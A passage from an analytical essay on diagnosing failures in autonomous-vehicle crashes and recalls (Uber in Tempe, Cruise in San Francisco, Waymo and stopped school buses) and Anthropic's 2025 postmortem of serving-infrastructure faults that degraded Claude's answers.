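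The replay also doesn't show which change prevented the simulated collision. The September version contained all of the changes to the software's rules, along with others that the NTSB does not list, so this was not a strict counterfactual rerun, in which only one thing changes. Because the new software labelled Herzberg correctly, we also can't tell whether the new rules would have saved her if the labels had kept changing. Uber could have tested this by running the old software with only the tracking history restored, and then again with only the label fixed as "pedestrian". If the car had avoided her in the first run, the discarded history would have been enough to explain the crash, even with a poor classifier. If it had avoided her only in the second, the classifier would have been the more urgent repair. The NTSB's reports give no results for runs like these.

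Volvo ran a cleaner comparison because it changed only one thing, replacing Uber's collision avoidance system with its own. It simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Volvo's automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them, often without stopping, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and its results seem slightly optimistic given the NTSB's account of the system's limits, which says it could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, supports the general conclusion. Thatcham drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the Tempe car's speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting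 it.

More recent work aims to automate part of this process. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for automatically analysing the causes of autonomous-vehicle accidents from recordings. Such tools could make single-change reruns easy enough to be routine, if the developer keeps the old software as well as the logs.

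## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. The taxi was empty and belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The NTSB wrote its own account of the Tempe crash using Uber's logs, but the most detailed account of the San Francisco crash comes from two firms that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what the company had told regulators and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

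Exponent found no evidence of a reported hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It also found that the car had lost track of the pedestrian, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and relied on a map with an error. Whether these findings are compatible depends on what counts as a failure or fault.

### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light, with the Nissan on the left. After the light changed, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then paused in the Nissan's. The times in this table are from Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) read the first two speeds off Exponent's graphs.

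| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
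| 0 | 18.6 | It hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 to 8.8 | Up to 7.7 | It moves off again and drags her about 20 feet |

Cruise's rules for how a car should respond to a collision depended on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian. After a side collision, which Cruise ranked as less severe, it was supposed to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.

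The software located the impact using the pedestrian's tracked position just before contact. By then she was so close to the car that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and triggered a pullover. Even under that rule, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled on the map, so the car drove on to find an acceptable place to stop.

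The car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet, but it stopped after 20 because her body was interfering with one wheel, which turned at a different rate from the others. According to Luu, a blogger who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car's monitoring software misclassified this as a failed wheel speed sensor. This false alarm was the only malfunction the car registered during the crash, and it probably kept the car from dragging her farther.

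### Errors without a failure

Exponent looked for failures by inspecting the car, reading its maintenance records and checking whether it had been in a "degraded state", which Cruise defines as having one or more recorded failures. The car was not in a degraded state immediately before the crash. Its right front camera had needed recalibrating that morning, and technicians had finished recalibrating it before noon.

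As in Tempe, checks like these could not reveal that software running normally had reached a wrong conclusion. Exponent's findings are consistent only if "failure" means a malfunction that the car or its mechanics had recorded. That is narrower than an execution failure. The collision-detection software was supposed to identify where the impact was and identified it incorrectly, which is an execution failure whether or not anything was broken.

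The map error is harder to reconcile with Exponent's statement. A mislabelled lane edge is an ordinary mistake in data that the software depended on, not a limit of what sensors can see. It is consistent with the statement only because nobody had reported it, or because map data count as neither hardware nor software.

Exponent also concluded that the car's intermittent classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the dragging. Cruise's collision rules treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, including objects the software could not identify. This was a better design than Uber's, in which a change of label could erase the car's record of a person's movement. But Cruise's rules still depended on the person's location, and the car had lost track of her.

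According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, and the map error was a contributing factor. Cruise likewise called the map error "not a leading cause" when it announced the reports. That ranking doesn't reflect what would have prevented the harm, because a correct map would probably have kept the car still even after the software misjudged the impact. The ranking makes more sense as a guide to repairs, because correcting the map would have fixed only one stretch of road. Another Cruise car in an inner lane would still have driven off if it mistook a frontal impact for a side impact.

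### The recall and the "desired" response

A month after the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed under National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recall 23E-086, explains that the cars were designed to pull over after many collisions and to stay still after others. The defect was that a car might pull over when this was "not the desired post-collision response", for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise estimated that 100% of the recalled units had the defect, so the problem was in the program rather than in one particular car.

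The filing does not state who wanted the other response or when they decided on it. If Cruise decided only after the crash that the car should have stayed still, then the car followed its specification and the specification was wrong.

Part of the standard clearly existed before the crash. The collision rules called for an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a pedestrian, and the impact was frontal. Under that rule, the pullover was an execution failure, because a correct rule received a wrong input.

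It is less clear that Cruise had a rule for a car that had hit someone and had not located them. The morning after the crash, Cruise staff prepared for a meeting with NHTSA. Their talking points, which Luu transcribed, included the line that they had "not identified a fault in AV response". Cruise's director of systems integrity planned to explain that the car had detected a minor collision, for which pulling over was the design response. By that reasoning, the car had behaved correctly given what it had detected. Yet at the meeting, according to Quinn Emanuel, the director and a regulator agreed that the last thing anyone would want is for the car to move with a pedestrian underneath, though recollections differ on who said it first. That intention was obvious to everyone in the room, but this doesn't show that anyone had made it a requirement for the software.

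Before the crash, San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, had also complained that Cruise cars were stopping unexpectedly in travel lanes and obstructing traffic and transit. NHTSA (2024) closed a separate investigation into cars that braked too hard or became immobilised. A rule to clear the lane after a minor collision is a sensible response to the SFMTA's complaint. Koopman suggests that such criticism may have led Cruise to its design, but considers letting a car decide by itself to move after hitting something that might be a person a poor approach to safety. The car waited about a twentieth of a second before it moved. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when the dragging had already begun, so a short compulsory wait might have let them prevent most of the dragging.

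The recall filing doesn't make clear which kind of failure Cruise thought it was fixing. Cruise describes the remedy as an update to the collision detection subsystem, which both detected collisions and chose the response. The update may have made the car better at locating an impact, or it may have changed the rule so that the car stayed still when in doubt. Cruise reported that a car with the new software would have remained stationary on 2 October, but either change could have produced that result. Cruise ran the test itself, as Uber did with its replay of the Tempe crash.

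### What the car could have done before the impact

Koopman used the two published reports to reconstruct the crash in more detail than either report's summary gives. His first criticism is that the Cruise car kept speeding up, by about 8 mph in total, during the 2.6 seconds when the pedestrian was walking across its lane. It did so because its learned prediction model predicted she would be gone before it arrived.

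The prediction was correct, so the model did not fail in execution. Koopman objects to the car accelerating because of that prediction, which left less time to react if anything unexpected happened. Koopman argues that this potentially broke California's traffic law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. The "or" leaves Cruise some room to argue that the car complied, since the pedestrian did clear the lane. But if the law did require the car to slow down, the fault was in Cruise's driving rules, which the car had followed.

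Koopman's second point is that the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have stopped in time if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, when it was 21.5 feet away. It did so about half a second too late. Koopman is right that stopping was physically possible, but the car would have had to respond instantly, because she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before the impact.

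The Cruise car had a much better opportunity to brake earlier, when the Nissan hit her. That was 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her and 2.1 seconds before the last moment for braking. The Cruise car travelled more than 50 feet in those 2.1 seconds. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation.

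Part of the explanation may be that Exponent also compared the car with human drivers. It estimated that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds, so a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman complains that Exponent keeps switching standards, sometimes expecting the car to perform like a capable robot and sometimes excusing it because a human could not have done better. Whether the late braking counts as a failure depends on which standard is used. Cruise cannot use the human standard to excuse the dragging, though, because Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

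For Koopman, the absence of a reported fault shows why investigators need the concept of a functional insufficiency, the ISO 21448 term for inadequate specification or performance. The crash involved both. The lidar's poor view of someone close to the bumper was a performance limit. From 4.8 seconds before the impact, the Cruise car's predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but its planning software checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path. The software was not tasked with assessing what a crash in the next lane might do. That looks like a gap in the specification, which better sensors would not have closed.

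### Was the event too unusual to design for?

Cruise's leaders thought the sequence was too strange for anyone to have planned for it. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, reportedly called it an "edge case". In talking points that Luu reproduces, the deputy general counsel argued that nobody could reasonably expect another car to hit a pedestrian and throw her over its roof into the Cruise car's lane. After a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, she agreed with a colleague that being asked to anticipate such things was an "insane hypothetical".

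This defence of the first impact is partly fair, because the exact path of her body was unforeseeable and most human drivers would probably have hit her. But the car had reason to slow down without foreseeing that path. It had tracked a pedestrian stranded in traffic a few feet away, and Koopman points out that she might just as easily have seen the Nissan coming and run back into the Cruise car's lane. Slowing down would have helped in either case.

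The defence is much weaker for the dragging. Rules for what to do after a collision exist only for rare events, and the car could have followed a safe one by doing nothing. Cruise's recall also described the hazard more broadly than its leaders had at first. It described a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground, which could happen without another car being involved. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have between one and ten of them a year. The day after the crash, engineers had raised the question of grounding the fleet until they had a fix, but Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it.

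Quinn Emanuel repeats Cruise's statement that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's closing summary of its investigation, lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three with injuries. The summary doesn't date the collisions, so the two figures may cover different periods.

### What the inquiry was asked to find

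Cruise asked Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. The lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but they left the safety of the cars to engineering experts. Exponent had that expertise, but its scope excluded a review of Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology, and it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software's design. So neither firm had the job of asking why Cruise let a car move on its own after hitting a person, or who had approved that rule. The NTSB had asked such questions about the Tempe crash and traced the lack of safeguards to Uber's safety culture. Because Exponent's question was narrower, it identified only a wrong judgement by one piece of software.

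The reports Cruise sponsored included findings that reflected badly on the company. Exponent published the last moment for braking and the unfavourable comparison with a human driver, and Quinn Emanuel harshly criticised Cruise's leadership. But Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise and could not guarantee their accuracy or completeness. Cruise noted that Exponent's causes were consistent with its own analysis, but this is weak confirmation because both drew on the same records. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the most favourable picture possible.

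Outsiders can check the order of events fairly well from the published timings, but they cannot check what the specification required before the crash, because Cruise blacked out the tables of collision responses and Exponent's discussion of when a pullover was allowed. Cruise described the omissions as confidential business information. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Smith notes that Cruise even blacked out the number of cameras on the car, and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

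Some witness evidence is also missing. In Cruise's internal review, one remote operator recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after Cruise had laid off about a quarter of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not establish exactly what the remote team had seen.

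The city told state regulators in SFMTA's *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) that the two reports were not an accurate or complete account, and objected to a settlement based only on documents that Cruise had commissioned. The state approved a settlement that June. Chiem (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* that Cruise would pay a $112,500 penalty and had promised more collision data. The penalty was for how Cruise had handled its response, not for how its car had driven.

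NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had stopped operating. Its two-page summary quotes Cruise's description of the defect and the company's statement that the new software would have kept the car still. The summary contains no separate finding on why the old software failed to do so.

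## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, with their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Cruise's recall filing had left unclear whether the company was changing a rule or improving its detection of impacts. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company sent to NHTSA on 10 December for 3,067 cars, is more specific about which parts of the software interacted and what Waymo changed. The repair also tested the diagnosis, because the violations should have stopped if Waymo had found and removed their only cause.

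### How a stopped car decided to drive on

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The company says this feature was in the software before the trouble began and had not previously made cars drive past school buses.

A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September. From then on, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. These cars had already recognised the bus and begun to yield, so the defect was in their behaviour after that point.

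Waymo's first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the behaviour. Waymo released a correction between 5 and 17 November, ahead of its normal schedule. The new software no longer ranked making way for a priority vehicle above staying stopped for a school bus with active signals.

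The recall came after the repair. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. Waymo left the cause field on the recall form blank, so this account of the mechanism is based on the company's description of the defect and the remedy.

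### A bad rule or a bad prediction?

One reading is that two rules had always conflicted and nobody had noticed. The car had to stay still for a school bus and also keep out of its way, and the software gave priority to the wrong rule. On this reading the defect was a specification failure, which did no harm as long as the software didn't classify cars waiting at school buses as being in anyone's way.

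The best evidence for this reading is that the car might be responding to "another priority vehicle". Suppose a robotaxi stops for a school bus and a city bus gets stuck behind it. The robotaxi really is holding up the city bus, so better prediction would not help. The car needs a rule requiring it to stay stopped anyway.

The other reading is that the prediction was at fault. A school bus letting children off isn't about to move, so a car waiting nearby isn't impeding it. Software that concludes otherwise has misjudged what the bus will do, which is an execution failure. The timing supports this reading, since the rule about priority vehicles already existed and the problem began with the new prediction method.

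But the timing doesn't prove the new predictions were worse. A method that correctly predicted that a bus would soon pull away could also make a car clear the road a few seconds too early, in which case better prediction would have exposed a bad rule. Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether the cars' judgements were mistaken. To find out, an investigator would have to compare each bus's predicted movement with what it did next.

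The software's history comes close to a counterfactual rerun with two parts that could change, although one combination is missing.

| | Clearing the way could win | Staying still wins |
|---|---|---|
| Old prediction method | Before the August release: no known cases of this behaviour | No reported trial |
| New prediction method | Mid-September to mid-November 2025: cars yield, then drive on | After 17 November 2025: violations continue, causes not established |

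If Waymo's account is right, both the rule and the new predictions were necessary for the harm, much as both unstable labels and a discarded tracking history were necessary for the crash in Tempe. Changing the order of precedence would stop this behaviour under either explanation, because a car that wrongly predicted it was in the way would no longer act on that prediction. Even a successful repair would therefore not have shown whether the predictions were wrong.

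The conflict of rules still seems the better description. If the rules were ranked correctly, a wrong prediction about the bus would do no harm here. Under the wrong ranking, the car would pass the school bus whenever the car really was holding up a priority vehicle, even if its predictions were perfect. ISO 21448 covers both kinds of insufficiency, so its terms don't settle which description is better.

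The table's "no known cases" also depends on how thoroughly Waymo had looked. Koopman argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the behaviour would be awkward for Waymo whether it was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had either missed it or not acted on it until the public complained. If it was new, Waymo's testing had missed it, and its many safe miles on earlier software had been a poor guide to how the new software would behave around school buses.

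Some passes may have had other causes even before the repair. Waymo's engineers were studying "increased rates" of passing, which suggests that the earlier rate was not zero. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the school district recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September. The other violations may have had a different cause, or Waymo may not have received citations for all of them by the time it filed.

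The incident that first drew NHTSA's attention is also hard to classify. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car came out of a side street in Atlanta on 22 September, stopped, and then drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports the company's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway and its lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. If so, the car had a detection problem, whereas the recall concerns cars that began to yield and then drove on. Waymo's first known case of the defect happened on the same day, but its recall filing doesn't give a location for that case.

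### Testing the diagnosis against later violations

The first complaint that the repair had failed relied on violations that happened before Waymo finished installing it. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the school district's lawyers pointed out that five violations had happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. They concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo was installing the software until 17 November, and all 19 of the district's violations had happened by 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old version.

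Later violations are better evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* quotes the district's description of a video from 1 December, in which a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students and had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. According to Waymo's dates, every affected car had received the repair by then.

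In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district recorded two or three more violations after the test, and its total had reached 24 by mid-January. Such a test could easily miss a fault that appears in a small share of encounters or depends on moving traffic.

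Unless the repair was incomplete, these violations show that the defect in the recall was not the only one that could make a Waymo car pass a stopped school bus. They don't show that the diagnosis was wrong. Waymo said it had identified a software issue that "contributed" to the incidents, which allows for other causes, although it also believed that its updates would fix the problem (Michigan Public, 2025). Koopman counts two failed fixes, which treats the violations as a single problem. Koopman's broader complaint is still fair, because the public had little reason to trust the next announcement of a fix.

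The district's figures allow a rough estimate of the repair's effect. The district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week up to mid-November. About five more followed by mid-January, or about one per school week if schools were closed for around three of those eight weeks. With such small counts, the drop could be chance. Even if violations had stopped, the cause might have been one of the "other enhancements" in the same release to how cars behaved around school buses.

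### The remote worker's answer on 12 January 2026

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, as Education Week (2026) reported. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), released on 3 March, gives preliminary facts about the best-documented violation since the repair but does not identify a cause.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

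The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to *remote assistance*, staff who give driverless cars information or advice from elsewhere. After another car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six. There was no collision.

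This doesn't look much like the defect in the recall. The NTSB doesn't mention the software determining that the car was in anyone's way, and a car on the other side of the road was hardly blocking the bus. Even if the November repair worked exactly as Waymo intended, the car might still have driven on after that answer.

The agent's answer was wrong, but it isn't yet clear why. If the agent had a clear view of the lights and stop arms, this was a human error. If the images were poor or out of date, "No" may have been a reasonable reply. The question was also badly designed for a one-word answer. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean either that the signals were off or that the vehicle wasn't a school bus.

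The car's part in the error also needs explaining. It had stopped for the bus, so some part of its software had probably registered a reason to stop, but it moved off after the wrong answer. In a letter of 17 February to US Senator Edward Markey, published with replies from Aurora (2026) and other companies, Waymo wrote that agents only advise and that the car can reject their suggestions. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, and the cars resolve most of their questions before an agent replies. A car may also ask for more context when it could confidently proceed without help, so the question alone doesn't prove that the car had failed to see the signals.

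Waymo also wrote that its cars are designed to reject unsafe path suggestions. That safeguard may not help when an agent wrongly tells a car that a school bus's signals are off. The car can check a suggested path against the obstacles around it, but if it accepts the agent's answer, driving on looks safe and legal. A safer design might let an agent's answer make the car more cautious, but never less cautious than its own sensors warrant. This would be another precedence rule, like the one Waymo changed in November.

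In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the incident casts doubt on companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, at least for answers of this kind. The office also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence. That question seems less useful, because by the office's own account the Waymo agents who don't need one work overseas. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant together are acceptably safe. That is the right test for whether Waymo should be on the road. To repair the system, though, engineers need to know whether to change the agents' training, the question, the images or the weight the car gives to an answer.

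The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports a finding that the NTSB had not made, and the article itself says the agency has yet to determine the probable cause. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report, has a more accurate headline. But it says the passing cars "prompted" the Waymo car to send its query, whereas the NTSB gives only the order of events. If other drivers' behaviour did make the car less certain of what it had detected, that would be an important fact about the software, and investigators would need the car's logs to establish it.

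The NTSB had not issued a final report by November 2026. Koopman expected one to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest. The agency has added a violation on 25 March to the case, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

### The regulator's second look

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also try to determine what caused the incidents that occurred after the repair. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the new software.

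The repair may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it, because the two periods differ greatly in length. The defective release was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA's earlier investigation stayed open for almost a year after the repair. If there had been 20 violations in the 10 school weeks before the repair and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. People were also looking harder for violations by then. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA treats the total as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, but its cars can pass a stopped bus without anyone issuing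 a citation. Koopman notes that Austin produced most of the reports because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

Several explanations fit the incidents after the repair, and different incidents may have different ones.

| Possible explanation | Kind of failure | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The old defect survives in some situations | Specification, if the new rule has gaps; execution, if the software does not follow it | Logs in which the car plans to clear the way for a priority vehicle despite active signals |
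| The car doesn't recognise active signals | Execution, in detection | Sensor recordings that show the lights or stop arm, alongside software output that marks them as inactive |
| A remote agent gives a wrong answer | Execution, if the agent erred; specification, if the question or the weight given to the answer was badly designed | A recording of the agent's screen, with times |
| The rules omit a situation, such as a bus approached from a side street | Specification | Written criteria that allow the car to proceed even when it has registered the signals |
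| A later software release introduced a new fault | Either | Violations concentrated in cars running one version |

Some public evidence points to a detection problem. After the repair, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that it had collected data with the district on buses' "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would help a car recognise when a bus's signals are on, but would be of little use for fixing an order of precedence. Waymo could also have collected the data as a routine precaution.

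The district's transport director told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop at all. At an ordinary stop sign, a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear. A system that had learned this pattern too broadly would drive competently but do the wrong thing at a bus, like the CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level. Koopman, who offers the idea as a topic for discussion, would expect this kind of trouble from a system that learns to drive end to end from data, because a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. Waymo's description of the defect, however, points to a conflict between separate functions.

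NHTSA had asked for most of the evidence in the table before Waymo filed the recall. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked for the software version in each incident and video of any remote assistance. It also asked for a synchronised display of the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, with a brief explanation of each decision that led to a potential violation. NHTSA asked under what circumstances Waymo allowed its cars to pass a stopped school bus, which is a question about the specification. It also asked how many stopped buses each car had encountered, which is needed to calculate a violation rate.

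With those records, Waymo could replay each later incident with one part changed. For example, engineers could force the software to register the bus's signals as active. If the simulated car stays still, the original problem was probably in detection or in the agent's answer. If it still drives on, the fault is in the rules or in how the software carries them out. Engineers could then restore the old prediction method and see whether that alone keeps the car still.

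The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, and Waymo refused. The company was more cautious in a 2026 recall over construction zones. It reports restricting freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes (Waymo, 2026). Such a restriction protects the public while engineers look for a cause, but it doesn't reveal the cause.

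### The recall over gates and chains

Seven months before the school bus filing, Waymo had recalled software in 1,212 cars after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it reacted afterwards. The "or" leaves open which part of the software failed, and the answer could differ between collisions. A car that hit a chain across a driveway may have failed to detect it. If the car did detect the chain, it may have had a bad rule about what it can drive through, or may have applied a good rule badly.

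Waymo's only description of the remedy is that it "includes a new software update", which doesn't narrow down the cause. The cause is marked as not reported. Waymo may well have known more, since it had been working on such collisions before NHTSA began investigating in May 2024, but it didn't put the details in the public filing.

The filing includes 16 collisions, 7 that NHTSA cited and 9 that Waymo reported later, the last on 11 December 2024. Waymo began installing the corrected release on 7 November and finished on 26 December, so the car in that last collision may have had either version. Even if it had the new one, the collision would be evidence only against Waymo's statement that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting a barrier, because Waymo had not published a diagnosis that the collision could contradict.

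## Anthropic's accounts of degraded Claude answers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has twice published an account of what went wrong after weeks of complaints that Claude's answers had got worse. Both accounts are far more specific than Waymo's filing on gates and chains, with dates, software versions and symptoms to check them against. The 2025 case was a very clear execution failure. The faults were in the systems that ran the model, and neither the model nor its objective had changed. In 2026 similar complaints had three causes of different kinds.

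### Three faults in the machinery

A trained language model is a large, fixed set of numbers called weights. Answering a request also takes software that picks a server, code that runs the weights on that server's chips, and code that chooses each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the answer. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's API, an interface that lets other programs call the model, or through cloud services from Amazon and Google.

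Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the 2025 complaints. The earliest fault was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature, which would let the model take in a million tokens at once. At first, the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the number, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

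On 25 August Anthropic also installed a faulty configuration on its API's TPU servers. These servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context. English answers might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic doesn't give the share of requests affected by this fault or by the remaining fault, which was in a compiler.

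The compiler fault affected how the TPU servers chose tokens. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving code picks at random among the likeliest. To find those quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the likeliest token. If a prompt asked for the capital of France, for example, the code could drop "Paris" and pick another token, even though the model had rated "Paris" the likeliest.

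Engineers had unknowingly hidden this fault for months with a workaround. They added it in December 2024, after noticing that the most likely token sometimes went missing. They later found a cause. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the calculation could produce different top tokens. In late August they deployed code that fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the separate fault in the approximate method. Anthropic confirmed that this fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

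The three faults differ when each component is judged separately. The number-format mismatch was the expected result of a compiler setting, but Anthropic's code had relied on different behavior. The TPU servers carried out the faulty configuration they had received. Only the approximate method clearly failed to do its own job. The verdict of faulty execution still holds for the service as a whole, because all three faults made it depart from Anthropic's stated standard that users should get the same quality whichever platform handles their request. Some of the results, such as Thai greetings in English answers, were also plainly unintended.

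### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August. On 9 September, Anthropic listed two resolved faults in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and said that engineers were still checking reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, also mentions an earlier notice of a fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, which fits the dates of the faulty TPU configuration.

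The overlapping faults made the reports confusing. Someone using Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API in the last week of August could have encountered two of the faults and perhaps all three, while someone using it through Google's cloud would almost certainly have encountered none. The routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, it would probably handle the follow-ups too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. As a result, some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

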